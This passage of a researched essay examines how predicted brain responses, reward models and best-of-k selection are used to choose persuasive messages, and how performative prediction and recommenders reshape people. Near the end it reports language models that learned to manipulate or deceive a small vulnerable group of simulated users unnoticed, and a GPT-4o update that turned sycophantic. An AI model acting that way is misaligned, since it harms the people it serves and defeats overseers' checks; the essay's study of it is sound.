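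*Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, pooling raw data from 16 fMRI datasets that cover 572 people and 739 messages, from health campaigns to product advertisements. Messages that evoked more brain activity linked to reward and to thinking about other people tended to do better with large audiences, and this activity added information that the scanned people's own reports lacked. The researchers told Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*, that the effect on large audiences was 0.22 standard deviations, which a common formula converts to a correlation of about 0.11. The co-authors had run the original experiments, so the pooled data may leave out other teams' experiments that found no such link.

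The studies also disagree about which brain activity best predicts success. Both Kickstarter samples and the later internet forecasts support using activity in the nucleus accumbens rather than the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. But Scholz, Chan and colleagues found that a network including the medial prefrontal cortex predicted success in large audiences. A sender who wanted to maximise a predicted brain response would first have to choose which response to target, and the best choice may differ between a crowdfunding page and an anti-smoking advertisement.

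### Replacing the scanner with a prediction

All these studies scanned people. Anyone who uses TRIBE v2 to score advertisements assumes that predicted brain responses forecast behaviour as measured ones do. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested this assumption on 48 YouTube videos, including music, comedy, lessons and talks. They describe their model as the winner of a 2025 brain-prediction contest, which was the first version of TRIBE, but the file they say they downloaded is TRIBE v2.

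YouTube publishes a graph showing which moments of a popular video viewers replay most. For each second of a video's first minute, Sahu and Pandey squared the predicted values across the cortex, averaged them and took the square root. The result estimates how strongly the brain as a whole should respond at that second. They then checked whether this estimate rose and fell with the replay graph.

Viewers often replay the openings of videos, and the predicted response also tends to change over a clip, so the two could correlate simply because both vary with position in the video. The researchers therefore removed the smooth trend over time from both series and correlated the remainders. This partial correlation averaged 0.058 (95% confidence interval -0.04 to 0.15), which is indistinguishable from zero. Soundtrack loudness scored 0.040 on the same measure, and the difference between the two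 was well within chance.

Several other checks gave the same result. Restricting the measure to particular brain networks, including areas near the front of the cortex that neuroscientists associate with value, made no real difference. Noise in the replay graphs could not explain the result either, because the graphs were consistent enough to allow a correlation of about 0.9. The study was too small to rule out a correlation below about 0.1, but it makes one above 0.14 unlikely.

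A less careful test would have overstated how well the model predicts replays. In music videos, the correlation before any correction ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, because both the replays and the predicted response were high at the start. When the researchers trained a further model to turn predicted brain activity into replay graphs, it reached 0.47. But predicting each video's graph from the average of the others also reached 0.47, without using any brain predictions. A company selling engagement scores could report the uncorrected correlation or the trained model's 0.47 in good faith, so a buyer should ask what the same test gives without the brain predictions.

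Sahu and Pandey's explanation is that averaging across people removes the useful variation. A model trained to match a typical brain learns the response people share and loses what is specific to a person or a moment. In support, they found a faint, borderline-significant signal specific to each video in TRIBE's visual input, but none in its predicted brain activity. They also built separate models for four people, but agreement among the four predicted responses did not track replays either.

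The explanation is also hard to reconcile with neuroforecasting, in which the reaction people share is supposed to predict how a crowd will behave. The missing deep regions may matter more. The predictions Sahu and Pandey tested covered only the cortex, so they left out the nucleus accumbens, the region with the best forecasting record in the Kickstarter and song studies. Adding it might help, although d'Ascoli and colleagues found that their predictions were weakest in the deep regions.

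Even if the theory is sound, the result might be close to zero. Suppose predicted activity has a correlation of 0.4 with real activity, real activity has a correlation of 0.11 with a message's success, and the prediction is linked to success only through real activity. The correlation between prediction and success would then be 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.044. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different kinds of data. A sample of 48 videos is too small to reliably detect an effect of that size.

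Replays are also an imperfect measure of attention, since people replay moments they missed as well as moments they enjoyed. And the neuroforecasting studies mostly tested predictions of which item would succeed, rather than which moment within it. Sahu and Pandey compared whole videos and found no link between predicted brain activity and views or likes. But only popular videos have replay graphs, and the least watched of the 48 had about 80,000 views, so the test could not show whether TRIBE can distinguish popular videos from unpopular ones. For now, platforms that rank posts by predicted clicks and viewing time have little reason to add predicted brain activity, because they can train their models directly on what users click and watch.

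The results for memory are more mixed. Rodrigues used TRIBE v2 to predict how well people would recognise short videos they had seen before, and compared its predicted brain activity with the output of its video model, taken before the step that predicts brain activity. The comparison is fair because TRIBE's prediction contains no information about the clip beyond what its input models extract. The brain-prediction step can only rearrange that information, possibly into a more useful form.

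| Test clips | Using predicted brain activity | Using the video model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 499 clips from Memento10k | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| 820 clips from VideoMem | 0.415 | 0.368 |

The figures are rank correlations, which compare the order of the predicted scores with that of the real ones. Rodrigues had expected the brain step to help on Memento10k, but it did worse there. The advantage on VideoMem held up in several checks, so it is probably real. Nobody yet knows what distinguishes the two collections, so a campaign couldn't tell in advance which of them its advertisements resemble. Specialised systems already reach correlations of about 0.67 to 0.74 on memorability without predicting brain activity.

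### Making images for a chosen brain response

A brain-encoding model can also guide an image generator. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that converts an ordinary picture into a list of numbers, then changes those numbers step by step to raise or lower the predicted activity in a chosen brain region. An image generator then turns the changed numbers back into a picture. Meta's advertising tool works similarly but uses predicted clicks instead of predicted brain activity.

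Most of the NeuroVolve results, including those for images tailored to individual brains, come from checking one model's predictions with another. The researchers scanned people to test whether the images worked for only one region, the amygdala, a deep brain structure that neuroscientists associate with emotion and anxiety. They averaged predictions from models of eight people's brains and scanned six other people. Each viewed 325 images twice, in five sets of 65.

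Images made to raise amygdala activity produced more of it than the neutral photographs they started from, but did no better than the existing photographs that the model had ranked highest. Images made to lower activity produced less on average than the neutral photographs, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study shows that the method can work on strangers, but with only six people it gives little idea of how much the effect varies from person to person.

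The most practical result for a sender is that they could have achieved about the same response by using a brain-encoding model to pick existing photographs from a large library instead of generating new ones. The generated pictures that raised activity were also mostly faces with strong expressions, which advertisers have long used without a brain model.

### From a brain region to a feeling

Many of the faces that raised amygdala activity were smiling, so a marketing tool that labelled amygdala activity as fear would have misclassified them as frightening. Activity in a brain region doesn't establish that someone is afraid just because fear often activates that region.

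An invented example shows how unreliable it can be to infer an emotion from brain activity. Suppose 10 of 100 video clips are frightening and 8 of those 10 produce a strong response in the amygdala, but so do 27 of the other 90, because they contain smiling faces, surprises or something else the region responds to. Of the 35 clips that produce a strong response, only 8, or 23%, are frightening. A viewer whose amygdala responds strongly is therefore probably not afraid, even though most frightening clips produce that response. Identifying an emotion from brain activity also requires knowing how often other things cause the same activity.

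A pattern of activity across the whole brain can be more specific than activity in one region, because fewer experiences produce the same pattern. Researchers still have to check these patterns against what people report feeling. TRIBE v2 correctly predicted which areas respond more to sentences about emotional pain than to those about physical pain, but reading about someone's grief is different from grieving. In their interview with Dolan, Scholz and her co-authors say that more work is needed to interpret the mental processes behind their results, and that a scanner is "not a 'mind-reading' tool".

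Activity in emotion-related brain areas may also predict a crowd's response better than that of the person in the scanner. The researchers told Dolan that this activity was a particularly strong indicator of how well messages did with large audiences, rather than just with individuals. The finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, a high emotion score could help a sender reach a crowd even if it doesn't show what any given viewer feels.

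A stronger emotional response does not always help the sender. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* found that web banners in a real anti-smoking campaign drew fewer clicks when smokers' brain responses to them more closely resembled those that accompany negative emotion. A campaign that chose its most upsetting banner on the assumption that fear motivates people would have lost clicks. It might also have left smokers feeling worse, which click counts do not measure.

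Researchers have applied similar methods to propaganda for political violence. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness*, a 2024 study, found that the similarity of viewers' brain responses to Islamic State propaganda videos predicted how persuasive the videos were. The predictive brain regions differed between two types of video. The study used measured brain activity, and none of the studies described here has shown that predicted brain responses could also predict persuasiveness.

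To show that a brain-encoding model can steer emotion, researchers would have to use its predictions to choose messages, show them to randomly assigned people, and ask those people how they feel, immediately and again some days later. They would also need a comparison group that saw messages chosen by a simpler method, such as picking the most expressive face. The NeuroVolve study came closest. Its researchers used predictions to choose images and scanned six people who saw them, but the results include no measure of what those people felt.

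## Choosing messages by their predicted effect

Best-of-k selection is the simplest way to use a response predictor to influence people. A sender produces k candidate messages, scores each with the predictor, and sends the highest-scoring one. The Ohio campaign's choice among twelve advertisements is an example with k = 12. The campaign's gain depends on how much the advertisements' true effects differ, how closely the scores track those effects, and how many candidates there are.

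### What the highest score is worth

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and *r* the correlation between those effects and the scores. Let *m* be the expected value of the highest of k random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For twelve draws, *m* is 1.63, so the winning advertisement's score will be about 1.63 standard deviations above the average score. For every standard deviation by which a score beats the average, the true effect beats its own average by only *r* standard deviations. Therefore

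expected gain = *r* × *s* × *m*.

If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and the correlation is 0.4, the campaign gains 0.4 × 1 × 1.63 = 0.65 points over running a version picked at random. With a perfect predictor, it would gain 1.63 points.

The winning advertisement's score greatly overstates this gain. Suppose each score is the advertisement's true effect plus an independent random error. For the correlation to be 0.4, the scores must have a standard deviation of *s*/*r*, or 2.5 points, so the winner's score will be about 2.5 × 1.63 = 4.1 points above average. A campaign that relies on this score expects a gain of 4.1 points and gets 0.65. The other 3.4 points are error, because choosing the highest score favours overrated advertisements. The campaign can correct for this by multiplying each score's distance from the average by *r*², here 0.16. This makes the forecast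 unbiased but doesn't change the ranking.

| Candidates (k) | *m* | True gain | Gain the raw scores promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.0 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.3 points | 8.1 points |

Going from 12 candidates to 1,000 doubles the true gain, which is worthwhile when a language model can write and score the extra 988 for a few dollars. It also doubles the amount by which the winner's score overstates its effect. A method that works well on average can still choose badly in a single case. With 12 candidates and a correlation of 0.4, the winner has about a one-in-four chance of being worse than the average candidate.

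The formula assumes that effects and scores follow bell curves and that the messages are independent draws from the same pool. Twelve slight rewordings of one script could have an *s* close to zero, so choosing among them with even a perfect predictor would gain almost nothing. The correlation also has to be measured on messages like the ones being compared. As the pooled experiments showed, a predictor can have a high correlation across many subjects and a low one among scripts for the same candidate. The correlation must also hold among the highest-scoring messages, which may be unlike anything in the predictor's training data. The 0.4 is only an illustration, since nobody has established a general value for political advertisements.

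### Instinct, experiments and prediction

A random pick is a fair stand-in for the judgement of experienced campaign staff, which the predictor would replace. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 campaign messages in survey experiments and asked political professionals and ordinary people to predict them. Both groups did barely better than chance. The professionals were more realistic about how small the effects would be, but they were not meaningfully better at telling which messages worked, and even the most experienced did no better.

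Rules of thumb drawn from past campaigns are not much safer. In the Swayable archive, the features that strategists care about together explained 32% of the variation in advertisements' effects on vote choice in 2018, 39% in the 2020 races below the presidency, and none in the 2020 presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues fitted the features to results that were already known, but a campaign would have to rely on them in the next election, when they often fail.

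The archive also gives real values for *s*, the standard deviation of true effects. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the 2018 value from 1.5 points to 1.4, and confirms the 2020 values of 0.5 points for races below the presidency and 0.3 for the presidential race. The table below uses these values to compare three ways of choosing among twelve advertisements: a predictor with a correlation of 0.4, an experiment that measures each effect with a typical error of 1 point, and perfect knowledge of the effects.

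| Race | Predictor | Experiment | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.9 points | 1.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

When advertisements differ a lot in their effects, as they did in 2018, testing them on people is clearly better than relying on a model's predictions. When they differ very little, the experiment's random error is much larger than the differences, and a mediocre predictor would do slightly better if its correlation with the actual effects stayed at 0.4. That correlation might fall, because small differences are probably harder for a model to predict too.

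A campaign can combine the two methods. Suppose *s* is 1 point and the campaign can afford to test twelve scripts with the same error of 1 point. Testing twelve random scripts and running the best one gains about 1.2 points. If the predictor first picks the twelve most promising of 1,000 scripts, the shortlist is about 1 point better than average, and testing adds roughly another point. Even a weak predictor therefore nearly doubles the gain from the same experiment. The experiment also helps identify some of the scripts that the predictor overrated.

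All these gains are changes in survey responses. For the 2020 races below the presidency, Hewitt and colleagues estimate that survey effects were about 100 times as large as effects in the field. Effects that small add up only over a very large audience. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments "can compound money's influence in elections", because the benefit goes mainly to campaigns that can afford to show their best advertisements widely. Cheap prediction would let a poor campaign find a good advertisement, but the campaign would still need money for airtime.

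### Choosing every reply in a conversation

A chatbot gives a sender many more chances to select messages, because it can choose each reply separately. Without selection, language models seem to persuade about as well as people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference. The best evidence on what selection adds comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*.

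The study consisted of three experiments with 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants (42,357 individuals, some of whom took part more than once). British adults recruited online rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model for an average of nine minutes, and then rated the position again. The researchers told the models to argue for the position and not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. A control group chatted about something nonpolitical, such as cats or dogs.

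To build a response predictor, Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and made partial copies of each, one ending at each turn. They then trained GPT-4o to predict from each partial copy how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the person's next message, whether the person would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the person would rate the conversation, which helped stop it from memorising the training examples. The resulting reward model could score a reply before anyone saw it. In the later experiments, the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant received the one with the highest score.

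| Chatbot | Effect without selection | Effect with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 5.9 points | 9.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 7.6 points | 9.8 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 points | 8.9 points |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 points | 9.7 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 points | 12.7 points |

On average, selecting messages by their predicted effect added 2.32 points to the open models' baseline effect of 7.3, an increase of nearly a third. It added only 0.63 points to the commercial models' baseline of 9.8. The first experiment with commercial models found no gain, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out the 0.80 points found in the second, larger experiment.

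Hackenburg and colleagues think the commercial models gained less because their extensive training makes their replies more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. In the selection formula, this means a smaller *s*. They also expect their method understates what selection could do, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. The differences might be larger if the reward model could choose between a story, a statistic and a question.

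Imitating successful conversations worked much less well than predicting which replies would persuade. Training the open models to copy 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A sender who wants to move opinions therefore gains more from a model that can judge replies than from a collection of replies that worked.

Selection made the smallest Llama model, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, trained and run through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could have refused to allow this use. But open models stronger than GPT-4o are now available,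 so a sender could probably train a comparable reward model without a company's permission.

### Personal data and lasting effects

Giving the models information about the person they were talking to made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues tried adding the person's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, training chatbots on personalised conversations, and using a reward model with personal information to choose replies. The last two methods also used nine further facts, including age, education, party and trust in AI. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5. The largest gains, just over 0.9 points, came when the reward model used the information to choose replies for open models.

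Personalisation helps only if different people respond best to different messages. If the same reply is most persuasive for nearly everybody, personal data will rarely change which reply a predictor picks. The small effect suggests that people differ less in what persuades them than political marketers often assume. A rule against using personal data would therefore leave most of a chatbot's persuasive power intact. A gain of 0.43 points could still matter to a sender who reaches millions of people at almost no extra cost.

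One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion. In one of the two sets of conversations, the effect fell from 8.8 points to 3.2. The researchers also gave some people a single 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of a conversation. Its effect fell from 6.1 points to 3.0, so after a month the conversation had almost no advantage over the message.

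The follow-up covered only GPT-4o without the reward model, so nobody knows whether the additional 2.32 points would last a month or fade as the advantage of conversation did. The reward model had learned to predict opinions at the end of a chat, so it did not select for replies whose effect would last. The participants had also agreed to a conversation and were paid for it, and most voters will not spend nine minutes debating tax policy with a campaign's chatbot.

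### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

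Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points for the open models. For the commercial models, selection added little persuasion, and the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. Other ways of making the models more persuasive reduced accuracy more. The most effective instruction, to supply plenty of facts and evidence, made the models 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

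The pattern seems to come from the quantity of information. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, with each extra claim worth about 0.3 points on average. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes will run out of well-supported ones sooner than a model that produces five. Selecting replies with the reward model also raised the number of claims, but by only 1.15 per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that selection added, so most of the gain must have come from something else about the chosen replies.

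To estimate what a determined sender could achieve by combining everything that worked, the researchers trained a second predictor on the experimental conditions and used it to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. They made each prediction with a version of the predictor that had not been trained on that conversation, and reported the observed effect rather than the predicted one. This avoids the exaggeration that comes from taking the highest predicted scores at face value. The 500 conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

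The participants received more false information, but its falsity doesn't seem to have helped persuade them. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information in a separate test, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the conversations became no more persuasive and, if anything, slightly less so. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims also had no extra persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

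### Side effects the score does not count

The selection formula can describe such side effects as well as gains. If a trait that varies between candidate messages, such as how alarming they are, has a correlation of *q* with the predictor's score, the chosen message will exceed the average on that trait by *q* × *m* standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, the chosen message will be about half a standard deviation more alarming than average when there are twelve candidates, and almost a full standard deviation when there are 1,000.

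If the predictor gives alarming messages higher scores, the campaign will send voters more of them, even if the predictor is wrong and the alarm persuades no one. This can happen without anyone on the staff wanting to frighten voters or noticing that the rejected scripts were calmer. To find out, the staff would have to measure how alarming the chosen and rejected scripts are.

Companies that train chatbots to please their users have already run into this problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking trips. The models learned to do this by manipulating or deceiving the users. In one test, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, and the model learned to identify and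 manipulate them. It treated nearly everyone else properly, so a company that checked its average conversation would have seen little wrong.

The experiments used old models and simulated users, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either. If a model can identify which users will reward flattery or bad advice, training on their approval rewards it for treating them differently. For the same reason, a persuasion score averaged over an electorate could hide serious harm to a small group of voters.

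Something similar happened with real users in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it within days. The model praised poor ideas and validated people's doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

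OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and its standard evaluations looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. User approval was a poor guide here because flattery raises approval while causing harm. A sender who selects messages by how good they make people feel would face the same problem, although OpenAI wasn't trying to change anyone's political opinions.

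### Errors in the predictor

Testing messages on simulated people adds another source of error, because the top-scoring message may owe its score to a quirk of the simulation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people reported their beliefs after each message from a persuasive chatbot. Roughly half barely changed their beliefs. The rest changed theirs substantially early on, then partly reverted. Language models told to play the person being persuaded did not reproduce these patterns.

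The researchers then built a more structured simulation, which keeps track of several related beliefs and updates them after each argument. A language model judging how humanlike the behaviour was gave this simulation 81 points out of 100, real people 80 and the ordinary simulation 65. This is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast of real people's opinions would be, since the judge may be wrong about people in the same ways as the simulations. More worrying for a sender, the two simulations ranked persuasive chatbots differently. A deliberately naive persuader moved an ordinary simulated person towards its position and a structured one slightly away from it. A campaign could therefore choose a different chatbot just because it used a different simulation.

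Training a writer model against a simulated audience is more likely to exploit the simulation's errors than choosing among finished messages is. Best-of-k selection can only pick a message the writer would have produced anyway. Reinforcement learning, which Meta used to push its ad writer towards higher-scoring text, can produce messages the writer would hardly ever have written before. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used it to train a small Llama model to persuade another language model, and the small model became about as successful as much larger ones. The improvement carried over to simulated audiences other than the one used in training.

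A gain in persuading a simulated audience may not carry over to people. In Cheng and You's study, 45 people generally judged the simulated audience's changes of mind to be reasonable, but this doesn't measure whether the trained model persuades humans better. Different language models learn from similar text and may share weaknesses that people lack. Even if the training fails to make messages more persuasive, the public receives messages that nobody has tested on people.

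### Selecting for truth or health as well

Choosing messages by their predicted effect is not harmful in itself. A health agency could use the method to find the leaflet that best explains a vaccine, and a campaign could refuse to run anything false. The usual way to discourage false claims is to change the goal of the selection. The sender can subtract a penalty from a message's score for each inaccurate claim, or discard messages that fail a fact-check and choose the most persuasive of the rest.

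A campaign can require accuracy without losing much persuasive effect. Suppose a fact-check rejects half of the Ohio campaign's twelve scripts, and that a script's accuracy is unrelated to its effect. The campaign then chooses among six, *m* falls from 1.63 to 1.27, and the expected gain falls from 0.65 points to 0.51. If staff write 24 scripts instead, about twelve will pass and the expected gain will stay at about 0.65 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' results make it plausible that accuracy and effect are unrelated, since fabricated claims didn't help the models persuade. Training on persuasive conversations also raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive. Fact-checking would reduce the effect more for a sender who relies on making many claims, because too few might pass.

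Even a fact-checker that is accurate on average can miss a serious falsehood in the script that is finally chosen. Imagine that 200 of 1,000 scripts contain a serious falsehood and the checker catches 180 of them. Only 20 of the 820 or so scripts that pass are false, but if the persuasion score favours these falsehoods, one of the 20 may well rank first. A person should therefore check the winning script again before it runs. Williams and colleagues found that using another model to filter out bad examples during training sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

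A misleading message would pass even a perfect fact-check if everything in it were true. Cheng and You base their method on a branch of economics called Bayesian persuasion, which studies how a sender can influence a rational audience by choosing what information to reveal. The sender often does best by revealing only part of the truth. An advertisement could accurately report that a candidate voted against a school budget and leave out that the candidate then voted for a larger one. To penalise such omissions, the predictor would have to estimate what viewers believe after seeing the advertisement and compare that with the facts.

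Health is harder to include than accuracy because its results come later. A stop-smoking service can count clicks within minutes, but it needs months to find out who has quit. If it trains its predictor on clicks, it will select messages that people click on. To select for quitting, it has to assign messages at random, follow up enough of the people who receive them, and keep doing so as the messages change. It also has to look separately at people who might react badly, since a message that helps most smokers could leave a few more anxious and no less likely to smoke.

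Finally, extra goals such as truth or health need enough weight to change which message is chosen. OpenAI already had a reward that discouraged flattery, but another reward it added later appears to have outweighed it. A sender who claims to select for truth or health should therefore be able to show some rejected messages that scored higher on persuasion than the ones it sent.

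## How acting on predictions changes the population

The calculations for choosing among twelve scripts treat the Ohio electorate as fixed. But once the campaign runs the winning advertisement, some voters change their minds, so the campaign's next poll, experiment and round of training all draw on a slightly different electorate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

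*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions undermine themselves. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it. The paper traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that nobody could reliably forecast an economy, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and reach. In the 1950s other economists, including Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, showed that a published forecast can still come true, because at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes as long as the outcome doesn't jump suddenly when the forecast changes slightly.

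### How a model gains accuracy by changing people

Developers normally train a predictor to make the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data with a population that depends on the model. They call the resulting average error the performative risk:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

Performative risk is a model's average error on the population that results when someone acts on its predictions. Here *θ* stands for the model's settings, *D*(*θ*) for that population, *Z* for one person in it, ℓ for the model's error on that person, and E for the average.

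The settings appear twice in the formula, so a model can reduce its error in two ways. It can fit people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or move people to where its errors are smaller, which they call steering. A model can steer in this sense even if nobody has chosen a direction.

Suppose, in a numerical version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, that a platform predicts whether users will watch a political video. Without intervention, half of its users would watch at a rate of 70% and the other half at a rate of 30%. The platform promotes the video to people it expects to watch and hides it from the rest. This moves each group's rate further from 50% than it would otherwise be, by a fifth of the distance between the prediction and 50%. A prediction of 70% therefore raises the first group's rate to 74%. The platform retrains on the new data and predicts 74%,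 which raises the rate to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, both the prediction and the rate settle at 75%.

| Model | Prediction for the first group | Share who then watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, but nobody acts on it | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

A stable model has the lowest possible error on the population that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The best model has the lowest performative risk of all. In the example, the best model predicts that 83.3% of the first group will watch, but only 76.7% do. It still has the lowest average error because people who nearly always or nearly never watch are easier to predict. The gap between the two groups has also grown from 40 points to 53. A company that looked only at the error would miss this change and conclude that it understood its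 users better.

Retraining reaches a stable model only under certain conditions, mainly that the population doesn't react too strongly to small changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that the stable and best models are close under similar conditions. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart in general. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data the company collects never contradict it. To find the best model, the company would usually have to try other models on its users, because existing data don't show how people would respond to them. "Best" means best only by the error or other score the company has chosen, which may have nothing to do with what is good for users.

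How much a company can gain this way depends on how much it can change people. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures this as the largest average change a firm could cause among its users by altering its algorithm. In its theoretical model, monopoly and personalisation increase this power, while competition and outside options reduce it. The Ohio campaign competes with its opponent, the news and voters' friends for attention, so it has far less opportunity to change people than a platform that chooses most of what they read.

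### Simulated users whose preferences shift

A recommender system, which picks the posts or videos each user sees, can increase viewing time by changing what users like. Suppose someone watches a varied feed for 5 minutes a day. If the platform shows them angry political clips instead, they watch for 4 minutes a day in the first month but 9 minutes a day after that. Over 90 days, they would watch 450 minutes of the varied feed or 660 minutes of the clips. A recommender trained to maximise today's viewing would choose the varied feed, while one trained to maximise viewing over the whole period would choose the clips, even if nobody had told it to change the user's taste.

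Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some preferences pay better. A platform may have more content for them, or people who hold them strongly may engage more than people with mild preferences. The researchers propose estimating such shifts before releasing a recommender:

1. Collect past records of what the system showed each user and what the user chose.
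2. Train a model to infer the user's preferences from that history and use them to predict the next choice.
3. Let the new recommender choose items for this simulated user, add each simulated choice to the history, and repeat.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with some standard of acceptable change.

Finally, they score how engaging the user would have found the chosen items with the preferences the user had at the start, and with the preferences the user would have developed if a recommender had picked items at random. Adding these two scores to the training goal penalises a recommender that makes its content engaging only by changing the user's preferences.

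All the results come from simulated users. The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so that a recommender would gain by pushing people towards those preferences. The table gives total engagement over a simulated history.

| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under random-feed preferences |
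|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender earned the most engagement, but users ended up choosing things that were worthless by their original standards. The penalty prevented most of this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-run recommender, a drop that a company that sells advertising would notice. Training for immediate engagement also shifted preferences, though less, so avoiding long-run training would not solve the problem.

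These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers instead trained and evaluated the recommenders with a model learned from past behaviour, the penalised version still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the model overestimated the unpenalised version's combined score, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on such estimates could choose the safer of two systems and still badly underestimate the harm done by the other.

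The hardest part is deciding what users' preferences would have been without the recommender. If the baseline is their initial preferences, every change is suspect, including a new interest in jazz or a change of mind after reading a good argument, and a system that followed this baseline strictly would try to keep people as they are. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see and consider all available content, but nobody can collect such data, so they use the random feed instead. That feed also influences people, and if most posts on a platform are hostile, most posts in a random selection will be too. They therefore present their baselines as changes they are fairly willing to trust, and accept that the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

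### Real users and engagement ranking

The usual baseline in field studies is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this baseline with the ranked feed on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. At about that time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of reaction, such as replying, reposting or staying on a post for two minutes.

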